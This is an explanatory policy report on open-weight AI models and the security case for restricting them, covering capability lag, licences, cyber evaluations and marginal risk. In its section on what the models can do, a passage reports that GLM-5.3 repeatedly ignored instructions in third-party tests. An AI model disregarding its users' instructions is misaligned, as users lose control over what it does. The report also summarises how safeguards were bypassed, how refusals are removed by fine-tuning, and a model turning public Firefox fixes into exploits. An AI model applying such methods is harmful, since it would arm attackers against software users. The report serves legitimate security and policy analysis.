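# Open release of frontier AI models and the security case for restricting it

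## What is an open-weight model, and how close are such models to the frontier?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, for anyone to download. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and offers only hosted access, in which people use an app, a website or a programming interface (API) to send text to the model and get answers from computers run by the developer or a cloud company. At the end of 2026, the most capable models are closed and come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The most capable open-weight models are mostly Chinese and reach a given level of ability some months later. Companies, security agencies and governments disagree over whether anyone should publish the weights of a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest general capability reached so far.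 Much of the argument is about what a developer permanently gives up by publishing and how many months open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

Training adjusts a model's weights until it predicts its training material well. This is expensive, and most of what the money buys ends up in the weights, which is why Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, treat access to weights, more than access to code or data, as the central matter for governance. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying for the training, and can also train it further. This further training, called fine-tuning, uses a comparatively small set of new examples to adjust the weights and change how the model behaves. For example, a company might fine-tune a model to write in the format of its own reports, or a criminal might fine-tune one to stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning can also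 add ability. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the Chinese developer Z.ai made GLM-5.3 better at programming than GLM-5.2 solely by fine-tuning the older model.

### From hosted service to open source

There are several arrangements between a purely hosted model and a fully open one, and developers often move through more than one of them with the same model. Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners in controlled environments (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026), then published the weights later. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, began selling hosted access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), published that day, reports that the company promised the weights by 4 November.

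The licence determines what people may lawfully do with released weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026), a lecture by a researcher who helps build open models, classifies the current licences. DeepSeek publishes under the MIT licence and Alibaba's Qwen team under Apache 2.0, both of which let anyone use, change, sell and redistribute the model. Other developers write their own terms. A company that sells hosted access to Kimi K3 needs a separate agreement with Moonshot above a $20 million threshold, and the GLM-5.3 licence requires a security review above $10 billion. Meta's licences list forbidden uses. Lambert does not count such licences as open source, and adds that courts have tested few of these terms.

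At the strict end of the range, open-source AI has a formal definition, published in 2024 by the Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the standard definition of open-source software since 1998. It requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a comparable system, all under terms that let anyone use, study, change and share the result. It does not require the data itself, but Lambert's own usage does. Few models qualify under his usage: he names OLMo from the research institute Ai2, Pythia from EleutherAI, SmolLM from Hugging Face, and Marin. The chip maker Nvidia comes close with its Nemotron models, publishing much but not all of their training data.

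Kimi, GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen are therefore open-weight models and not, strictly, open-source AI, though everyday usage is looser. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) states that "open source", for AI models, mainly means open weights. The difference matters for science because nobody can rebuild a model from its weights alone or check what went into it. It matters much less for misuse because the weights are enough to run and alter the model.

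### What a developer gives up by publishing

If Anthropic finds that somebody is using a Claude model to write malware, it can close the account, add a filter or take the model down. Moonshot can do all of this on its own service, but it can do nothing about a copy that someone downloaded in November. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, describes the control that developers lose when they release weights. The developer cannot recall the weights, because people can copy and redistribute them without limit. It also cannot monitor what happens on private machines or prevent others from altering the model, including its safeguards, the measures that stop a model from helping with harm. The download does not include filters and account monitoring, which are part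 of the hosted service. It does include trained refusals, since they are in the weights, but fine-tuning can often reverse them.

Users have good reasons to want this loss of control. AISI also points out that a business that builds on downloaded weights has a model no supplier can change or withdraw, and can keep all its data on its own machines.

A licence is a weak replacement for technical control. Özcan and colleagues cite Meta, whose terms prohibited military use but whose models were allegedly used in Chinese military work. Meta could object to that use but had no way to switch the models off.

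Running a model also takes much more hardware than downloading it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, which fill 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte each, or 1.4 terabytes at half a byte, a common compression. Even the compressed version needs at least eight data-centre chips with 192 gigabytes of memory each, and more to serve many users. K3 is a "mixture of experts", a design in which each step of the computation uses only a fraction of the weights. Amazon's Ergo, which has the same design, uses about 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion weights at a time. This reduces the amount of arithmetic, but all the weights must stay in memory because the next step may need different ones.

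Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights let other companies host the model on their own computers, so Moonshot had a commercial reason to publish them as well as a public-spirited one.

Only companies, universities, governments and well-funded criminals can run the largest open-weight models themselves. Everyone else can rent access from a host, which could monitor use, though the original developer has no say over how carefully it does so. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, against $85 with the closed Claude models it compared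 them to. Smaller models can be run without renting, and some fit on a personal device. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reported in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches models that fit on consumer graphics cards within a year. If so, hardware requirements delay wide access to a given ability by about a year but don't prevent it.

### Who publishes what at the end of 2026

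Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026, according to *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. The weights of K3.1 Pro, now the largest open-weight model by parameter count, followed on 4 November. In September, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) listed K3 among the most capable open-weight models, along with GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8. All four are Chinese. Amazon released the strongest American open-weight model, Ergo, on 1 December. Anthropic's Claude models, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4 are closed.

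Several companies release the weights of some models and keep others closed. OpenAI published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025, two days before it released the closed GPT-5. Epoch AI rates gpt-oss-120b at about 141 and GPT-5 at about 150 on its general capability index. Google gives away its Gemma models but sells access to Gemini. Alibaba has published many Qwen models but offers others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through an API. A company that sells access to its best model has a reason to keep that model's weights private, while one that is short of customers or computing capacity has a reason to give them away.

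### How many months behind

Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Researchers usually estimate it by finding the first closed model that scored as high as a given open model on a set of tests, then counting the time between the two.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on 3 December 2026 using the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese open model, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Ergo, the best American one, scored 323, which Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Raschka's figures for earlier models, measured on the day their weights were released, show no steady narrowing: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for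 DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3. Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, had looked at similar gaps and predicted that an open model at the frontier would be released that day, but none was.

Epoch AI's estimate concerns cybersecurity alone, meaning here the skill of finding and exploiting weaknesses in software and networks. Its difficulty is that different models have taken different tests. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the solution, a formula that places models and tests on one scale:

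predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and α measures how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch first estimates D and α from many models' results, including results on 34 added cybersecurity tests. It then holds D and α fixed and finds the C that best fits each model's scores. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GLM-5.3, then the best open-weight model, had a C of 160. GPT-5.4, from March, had 157, and GPT-5.5, from April, had 162, so GLM-5.3 was about level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Some of these estimates of C rest on only a few tests.

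In its own tests, AISI found that open-weight models lagged the frontier by four to seven months in July 2026. The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on these tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. The higher figure comes from simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack alone. One such attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far there as Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. AISI treats the second result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks, and notes that the networks have no active defenders. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

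In July AISI declined to say whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Open-weight models have since repeated it, or nearly repeated it. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, and had argued for restricting such models. Epoch's index also puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview, so the two may not be equally capable. But AISI, which sells no models, reached a similar result in December. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that the open model matched the closed one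 on three new and better-protected networks. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights had come out in November, about five months after Mythos 5 was released in June.

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because they use different end dates. Raschka's lag for K3.1 Pro was 64 days on 4 November, when the weights came out, and had grown to 93 by December because no better open-weight model had appeared. Epoch also counts back from the date of its analysis. If it counted back from August, when Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the same scores would give a lag of roughly four to five months. That is well within the range AISI found by comparing release dates, so the two cybersecurity estimates disagree less than they seem to.

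The lag also varies by subject. On Epoch's general index, the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. An estimate from October 2025 had put the average at three months. On a test of reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, Epoch found a lag of about seven months. Developers choose what to train for, and the results differ by field. Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, can also shorten the lag in the fields those outputs cover.

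The measured lag also depends on whether a benchmark's questions are public. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. The most likely explanation is that developers train towards public tests, knowingly or not, and that open-weight developers gain more from doing so. If so, public tests understate the lag by several months. The size of the effect is uncertain because the analysis has only about 110 data points, but it is as large as most of the differences between the headline figures for the lag.

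Estimates of the lag can differ even between two indexes from the same testing firm. On Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, K3.1 Pro matches Claude Fable 5.1. On the firm's other main measure, the Intelligence Index, Willison recorded that K3.1 Pro scored 55 in October against 53 for Fable 5.1, and only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Someone who looked only at the Intelligence Index would have concluded that the lag was very short.

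Test scores leave out much of what makes a model useful or dangerous. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own office work, including designing graphics and writing short research reports, with roughly the context a new employee would get. No model was reliably good enough. The closed models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding, but Mantell and Stewart write that the open-weight models struggled even with those. The trial was small, with one attempt per task, but its results are consistent with those of the private benchmarks.

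Tests also become outdated as models improve. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* scores models on the tests of their own period, and on those DeepSeek V3 had nearly matched GPT-4o by December 2024, with 94.1 points to 95.5. But OpenAI had by then previewed o1, its first model trained to reason at length, and attention was moving to harder problems that neither DeepSeek V3 nor GPT-4o could solve. An open-weight model can therefore catch up on old tasks just as closed models start to become useful for new ones.

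All these estimates compare models that people outside the developer could test. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, which would make the lag behind the best existing model longer than any figure here. But a private model only helps defenders once they can use it. AISI calls the gap a preparation time, when people with access to the strongest closed systems can find and fix weaknesses before others have the same ability without the safeguards. From April, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. By Anthropic's account, the defenders had about five months before GLM-5.3 made comparable abilities available to anyone.

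## What can go wrong when the weights of a powerful model are public?

The security case against publishing a powerful model's weights rests on four claims: the model can do something dangerous, people can remove its safeguards, someone who wants to cause harm will obtain the model and the hardware to run it, and the people they attack will not be ready. All four must be true for a release to lead to serious harm, so a critic needs to refute only one. Each claim requires a different kind of evidence. Tests with the safeguards switched off show what a model can do, and attempts to defeat the safeguards show how well they hold. Only records of real attacks can show who is using the model. Readiness depends on whether defenders can repair a weakness faster than attackers can exploit it.

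For cyberattacks, the evidence for the first two claims became strong during 2026. There is much less evidence for the third, and the dispute is mainly about the fourth.

### What the models can do

Outsiders have examined Z.ai's GLM-5.3 more closely than most open-weight models. Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, found in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, but others have since published similar results. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security firm Irregular. This was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that Japan's AI Safety Institute, a public body,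 found GLM-5.3 more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code.

The most informative test used real software, the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, publishes the code of its security fixes before the update containing them reaches users, an interval security researchers call the patch gap. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes how Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could take advantage of this gap. Epoch AI gave the model a version of Firefox and the code changes Mozilla had published since. Without human help, GLM-5.3 identified the security fixes, worked out what flaws they repaired, and built an attack on users who did not have the update yet. Merely loading a web page would have let the attacker read files on a user's computer, including saved passwords. The attack cost about $1,000 in computing.

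The method worked on all six Firefox releases that Epoch tried, from 17 September to 26 October, and took between 12 and 48 hours each time. A Russian-language news report, *GLM 5.3 превращает исправления в уязвимости* (2026), adds that the published fixes were not enough by themselves. In every run, GLM-5.3 also had to find an unpublished flaw to escape the isolated process in which Firefox displays web pages. The report also says that the same method failed against Google's Chrome browser, even though Epoch spent about $100,000 on the attempt. GLM-5.3 can therefore break some widely used software cheaply, but not all of it.

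Closed models can do considerably more. AISI tests models' hacking ability on simulated networks it calls "cyber ranges". In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI then built harder ranges. The hardest, Zero Energy, took five months to design, build and secure. Earlier ranges had contained a deliberate weakness for models to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy and gave it stronger security controls. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. On 1 December, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had broken into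 the range in every run they completed. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected it to withstand attack for much longer.

| Model | Runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems given only a general goal.

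The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. AISI had also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

Switching off the safeguards would hardly be a limitation in a test of an open-weight model, because the test would measure roughly the capabilities available to a determined user who runs the weights privately.

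GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November. If open-weight models keep trailing closed ones by four to seven months, the gap AISI measured in July, one of them will match it between about March and June 2027. The most recent comparison, in which Kimi K3.1 Pro matched a closed model about five months older, suggests April 2027. These dates are extrapolated from a few data points, and a Chinese developer could fall behind for lack of chips or decide that a model this good at hacking should stay closed. But open-weight models have already repeated, or nearly repeated, the jump that closed models made in April.

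### How well the safeguards hold

In their September report on GLM-5.3, Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic also tested the model's safeguards. In simulated attacks, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The comparison may overstate Claude's advantage, because Anthropic chose the techniques and has probably protected its own models against the methods it knows. Even so, a failure rate of at least 64% is high for GLM-5.3.

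Fasano and colleagues write that Z.ai released GLM-5.3 without meaningful safeguards. But Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai said in August it had added several layers of protection: systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai also held the weights back for about two weeks for safety testing, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A download of the model includes the trained refusals but not the screening or monitoring systems, which helps reconcile the two accounts.

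People can also retrain an open-weight model to stop refusing requests, which takes little effort according to *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026). *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), similarly warns that people who host an open-weight model themselves can circumvent its safeguards. Unless developers find safeguards that survive retraining, it is reasonable to assume that anyone with the weights and some skill can use all of the model's capabilities.

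### Who has used them

Few real attacks using open-weight models have been publicly documented. In July 2025, CERT-UA, the Ukrainian government's computer emergency team, described malware called LAMEHUG that had targeted Ukrainian officials. It used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, to generate commands, which it then ran on the infected computers. CERT-UA linked the malware, with moderate confidence, to a Russian state hacking group. The model added little, since a competent programmer could have written the commands in advance. The malware also reached Qwen through a hosting service, which could have blocked its access.

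In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents in an automated cyberattack on Taiwan's government. An agent is software that lets a model take actions such as running programs. It is unclear whether the attack involved open weights, because Axios does not name the model and open-source agent software can use a closed model as easily as an open one.

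The best-documented attacks used closed models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage in September 2025, until Anthropic detected the operation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report* (2026) covers further cases from December 2025 to August 2026, all of which involved hosted Claude models. The report is evidence that keeping weights private doesn't prevent misuse, but it is poor evidence that criminals prefer closed models. Anthropic can study what its own customers do, but nobody can study what happens on a private machine, so open-weight models could be behind many attacks without leaving any record.

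In the same report, Anthropic warns that AI speeds up every stage of an attack, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, and lets attackers with few resources reach more victims. It considers this a greater danger than a model's ability to write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw, which commentators often focus on. If Anthropic is right, a model could do harm well before it can do what GLM-5.3 did to Firefox.

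In a July 2026 statement, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, distinguished the threat from rival governments from the threat from individual criminals. His main worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has and use them for military superiority or repression. He considers it irrelevant to this threat whether anyone publishes the weights, because such a government can train a model in secret and give it only to its army and security services. His second worry is misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He thinks open weights may carry a higher risk of this than closed models because nobody can withdraw them and it is very hard to monitor their use.

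The distinction is sound, but US policy papers do not always keep to it. *Red Lines* (2026) describes Chinese AI as a serious and growing threat to American national security, and notes that at least seven Chinese developers now produce formidable systems and release them with open weights. China would have those abilities even if all seven kept their weights private. Publication makes a difference to everyone else, including criminals and governments that cannot train a frontier model themselves. Those governments fall between Amodei's two categories because they can afford the hardware and employ skilled hackers, but a closed developer could refuse to serve them.

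A model could also cause harm that its user doesn't intend, even if nobody has removed its safeguards. The four claims above leave out this risk. In separate tests, Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. The developer of a hosted model can look for such behaviour across all its customers and correct it, but people who have downloaded a model must notice the problem and install a better version themselves.

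### How much a release adds

Evidence that someone could do harm with an open-weight model does not establish that its release was a mistake, because they might have been able to do the same harm without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging releases by their marginal risk, the harm that a release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and models:

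marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

In the framework proposed by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, an analyst specifies the threat, then estimates the existing risk and how well existing defences cope with it. The analyst next shows how much risk open models add, called the marginal risk, and how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions behind the whole assessment. When the researchers applied the framework to the studies of the time, they found that most had not measured marginal risk. Many had shown that a model could help with something harmful without comparing it with a search engine.

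The Firefox attack is a good cyber example because everything except the model was already public. Without GLM-5.3, attackers would still have had Mozilla's fixes, and specialists have long known how to work backwards from a fix to the flaw. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) made the broader point that researchers can already find many of the bugs that models like Mythos find. An attacker without such specialists could have tried a closed model, but risked being refused or losing the account. With GLM-5.3, the same attacker needs about $1,000 and one or two days. The release adds little to what a well-staffed intelligence service can do, but it greatly helps criminals who could not have carried out the attack before. Estimating the marginal risk would require knowing how many such criminals there are and what stopped them before, which the experiment was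 not designed to find out.

The right comparison also includes other open-weight models. Moonshot published Kimi K3 in July, before GLM-5.3, and CAISI found that K3 was better at developing exploits than GLM-5.2, with a score of 32% on a benchmark called ExploitBench. In November, Moonshot published the still stronger K3.1 Pro. If Z.ai had kept GLM-5.3 closed and Moonshot had changed nothing, attackers would have had to wait a little over two months for a model at least roughly as capable. A simple way to express this is

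added harm ≈ extra harm per month × months until an equivalent model would have appeared anyway

Two months of extra harm matters, especially while defenders are still fixing flaws, but it is much less than the total harm that people will ever do with GLM-5.3. People who warn about a release tend to imply that it would cause all of that harm.

Judging each release by its marginal risk can seriously understate the combined risk of many releases. Z.ai and Moonshot could each point to the other and truthfully say that its own release changed little, even though together they made a dangerous ability available to everyone. Each release also raises the baseline for judging the next one. Marginal risk is therefore a good measure of the effect of one developer's decision when the others' decisions are fixed. But a government considering a rule for all developers should compare a world where they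 all publish with one where none do. That difference can be large even when every release looks harmless on its own.

The comparison is harder to make in biology. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak already has textbooks, scientific papers and search engines, as well as hosted models that refuse or filter dangerous questions. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would answer those questions privately, but it would not supply materials, a laboratory or practical skill. Its marginal risk depends on how often a lack of advice stops people, which researchers can test by giving comparable groups a realistic task, with and without the model. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an exercise of this kind run for the research organisation RAND. Teams planned an attack using either the internet alone or the internet and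 a language model, and there was no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. Today's models are far more capable, so that result is weak evidence about the risk they pose.

CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer biology questions than American models did, but this doesn't show that its answers would help a beginner carry out a biological attack. The missing evidence matters more in biology than in cybersecurity. Cyberattacks are frequent and most do limited damage, so a government can watch whether they become more common after a release and adjust its policy. A deliberate pandemic would be rare and could kill millions, so a government can't safely wait for one to happen before it acts.

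### Whether wide access helps defenders or attackers

The strongest security argument for publishing weights is that defenders need them. The July 2026 industry letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), accepts that developers lose control of released weights and that altered versions are difficult to trace. But it argues that when attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Wider access would also let more people find and repair flaws. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced defensive tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source software developers, not only to those whom a few closed-model companies select.

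Defenders also use these models. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. Hugging Face then used an earlier GLM model to strengthen its systems. Guillermo Rauch, who runs the web-hosting company Vercel, said that his engineers had tested GLM-5.3 for finding bugs and that he expected its low price to help defensive work. Epoch told Mozilla about the unpublished flaw that GLM-5.3 had found in Epoch's Firefox experiment, and Mozilla fixed it in the release of 27 October.

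Anthropic agrees that defenders need strong models but would give them access first. It supplied Mythos Preview to selected defenders about five months before GLM-5.3 made similar abilities public. Z.ai also began with selected partners, but published the weights about two weeks later. Each arrangement fails some defenders. A volunteer who maintains a small but widely used program may never get into a closed company's programme. Z.ai's approach gives the volunteer access, but attackers get the model at the same time, and its partners have only two weeks' head start to find and repair flaws in large systems.

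Both sides have commercial reasons for their positions. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free models undercut that business. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models. The letter's other signatories include Meta and Mistral, which publish weights, and CrowdStrike, which sells cyberdefence.

Whether defenders benefit more depends partly on timing, and more capable models may favour attackers for a while and defenders later. Both sides can use the same model to find a flaw in a program. Attackers then have to build an exploit, while defenders have to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, and the fix itself can reveal the flaw to attackers. A better model speeds up finding flaws, writing fixes and building exploits, but it does much less to speed up installation, which depends on release schedules and on people applying updates. Attackers therefore have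 an advantage for as long as machines remain unpatched. Defenders gain a lasting advantage because a repaired flaw is gone from every updated copy, and a developer can search new code for flaws before anyone outside sees it.

The PHP flaws of October 2026 show how close the race between attackers and defenders can be. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, and reported two critical flaws. PHP's maintainers issued emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that word of the flaws leaked early. Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before fixes were in place, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers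 had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) found no reports of mass exploitation.

The defenders found the flaws first and seem to have avoided the worst harm, though five days is a short time to judge by. They apparently did so without open weights, which supports the view that access to closed models can be enough. But they had a head start only because the people who found the flaws reported them, and attackers needed less than a week to produce a working exploit. A site owner who took a month to update would have been exposed for most of that month. Epoch therefore advises software makers to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, and to avoid publishing several fixes at once when an attacker could combine the flaws they address.

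Amodei accepts much of the letter but disputes the claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly and with widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated COVID-19 vaccines. Software makers can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine must go through trials and production before health workers can give it to people one at a time. Giving more researchers a powerful model might shorten vaccine design but would do little to speed up the later steps.

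Amodei presents this as a worry that testing should settle, and nobody has shown that a current open-weight model could help a beginner that much. But if one could, the letter's argument from cybersecurity would not apply to it.

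## What is lost when powerful models stay closed?

Keeping a model's weights private may prevent some attacks, but it also takes benefits away from people who would have used the weights lawfully. Supporters of open release argue mainly that it lowers prices, gives users control over their data and their access to the model, lets outsiders study the model, and keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. Some of these benefits don't require the most capable models. A clinic that wants to keep patient records on its own computers may need only a small model that nobody considers dangerous, while a researcher studying how the most capable models behave needs one of those models. A government that restricted only the most dangerous releases would give up only the benefits that depend on them.

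### Lower prices and more competition

Anthropic sets the price of using a Claude model. Any company with enough chips can host a DeepSeek model, and competition between hosts pushes the price down towards the cost of the computing.

Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, compared closed and open models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use many of both through one interface. Closed models cost six times as much on average and did only about 10% better on benchmarks, yet they accounted for 80% of the tokens and over 95% of the revenue. Nagle and Yue then simulated customers switching from a closed model whenever an open one was both cheaper and better on benchmarks. In the simulation, average prices fell by more than 70%, which across the whole market would have saved customers about $24.8 billion in 2025. The estimate is rough,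 since OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market. Not all of the $24.8 billion was wasted, because some customers were also paying for things that benchmarks don't measure, such as reliability or not having to rebuild their software.

Price has mattered more since then. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026), a Bank of Italy paper, estimates that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in one week of July. The closed models' traffic still almost tripled over those six months, so their rivals grew mainly by winning new business. Some customers did switch. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

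Open models save less money near the frontier. Taboga reports that running one large set of tests cost $2,437 with the open model Kimi K3, $3,443 with GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 with Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2, an older and weaker open model, cost $712. Moonshot set K3's price before it published the weights, so these figures don't reflect any later competition between hosts. Closed models can also be cheap. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter's traffic, lists Google's closed Gemini 2.0 Flash at about $0.15 per million tokens, while Taboga gives an average of $0.23 for open models in 2025.

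Open models can keep prices low only if somebody keeps paying to train new ones, and a host that spent nothing on training can undercut the model's developer. Even the Open Source Initiative, which campaigns for openness, warns in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that those who maintain widely used open models may lack the money to continue. Investors seem to have worried about this too. When Moonshot unveiled K3, shares in Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, fell 35% in three days, and those of MiniMax, another Chinese developer, fell 17%. Other news moved markets that week, but Alibaba and Tencent, which have large businesses besides AI, lost less than 2%. Cheap open models may therefore last only as long as their developers have another source of income or patient investors.

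### Control over data and supply

An organisation that has a model's weights can train the model on its own data while keeping that data in-house. BOE, a Chinese display-panel maker, combined Chinese open-weight models with data from its production lines to build a model for its factories, according to People's Daily.

A hosted model can suddenly become unavailable. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* recounts how, in June 2026, export controls forced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for nearly three weeks after Anthropic and the White House disagreed over a security vulnerability. No government could have shut off weights already on customers' computers that way. People can still use Meta's Llama models, for example, even though Meta no longer updates or supports them. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* found that Llama models were still by far the most downloaded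 Western open models in late 2025.

Few organisations can take full advantage of an open model. Taboga points out that to do so they need chips, machine-learning staff and ways to test and monitor the model. Banks, hospitals and public bodies often also want a supplier that accepts legal liability, which they don't get by downloading a model. Most customers will therefore rent an open model from a host, which handles their data and can cut them off. If it does, they can move to another host and keep the same model, whereas a company that Anthropic cuts off from Claude cannot get it elsewhere.

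An open model also gives its users less independence from developers as it ages. Hugging Face (2026) reports that engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average. The old weights still work, but anyone who wants newer abilities needs a developer to release new weights.

### Research on the model itself

Hosted access gives researchers only a model's answers, while having the weights also lets them measure what happens inside the model, change parts of it, retrain it and run exactly the same version years later. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) concludes that closed models are generally unsuitable for research that evaluates models, compares them or explains their inner workings, partly because their developers disclose too little.

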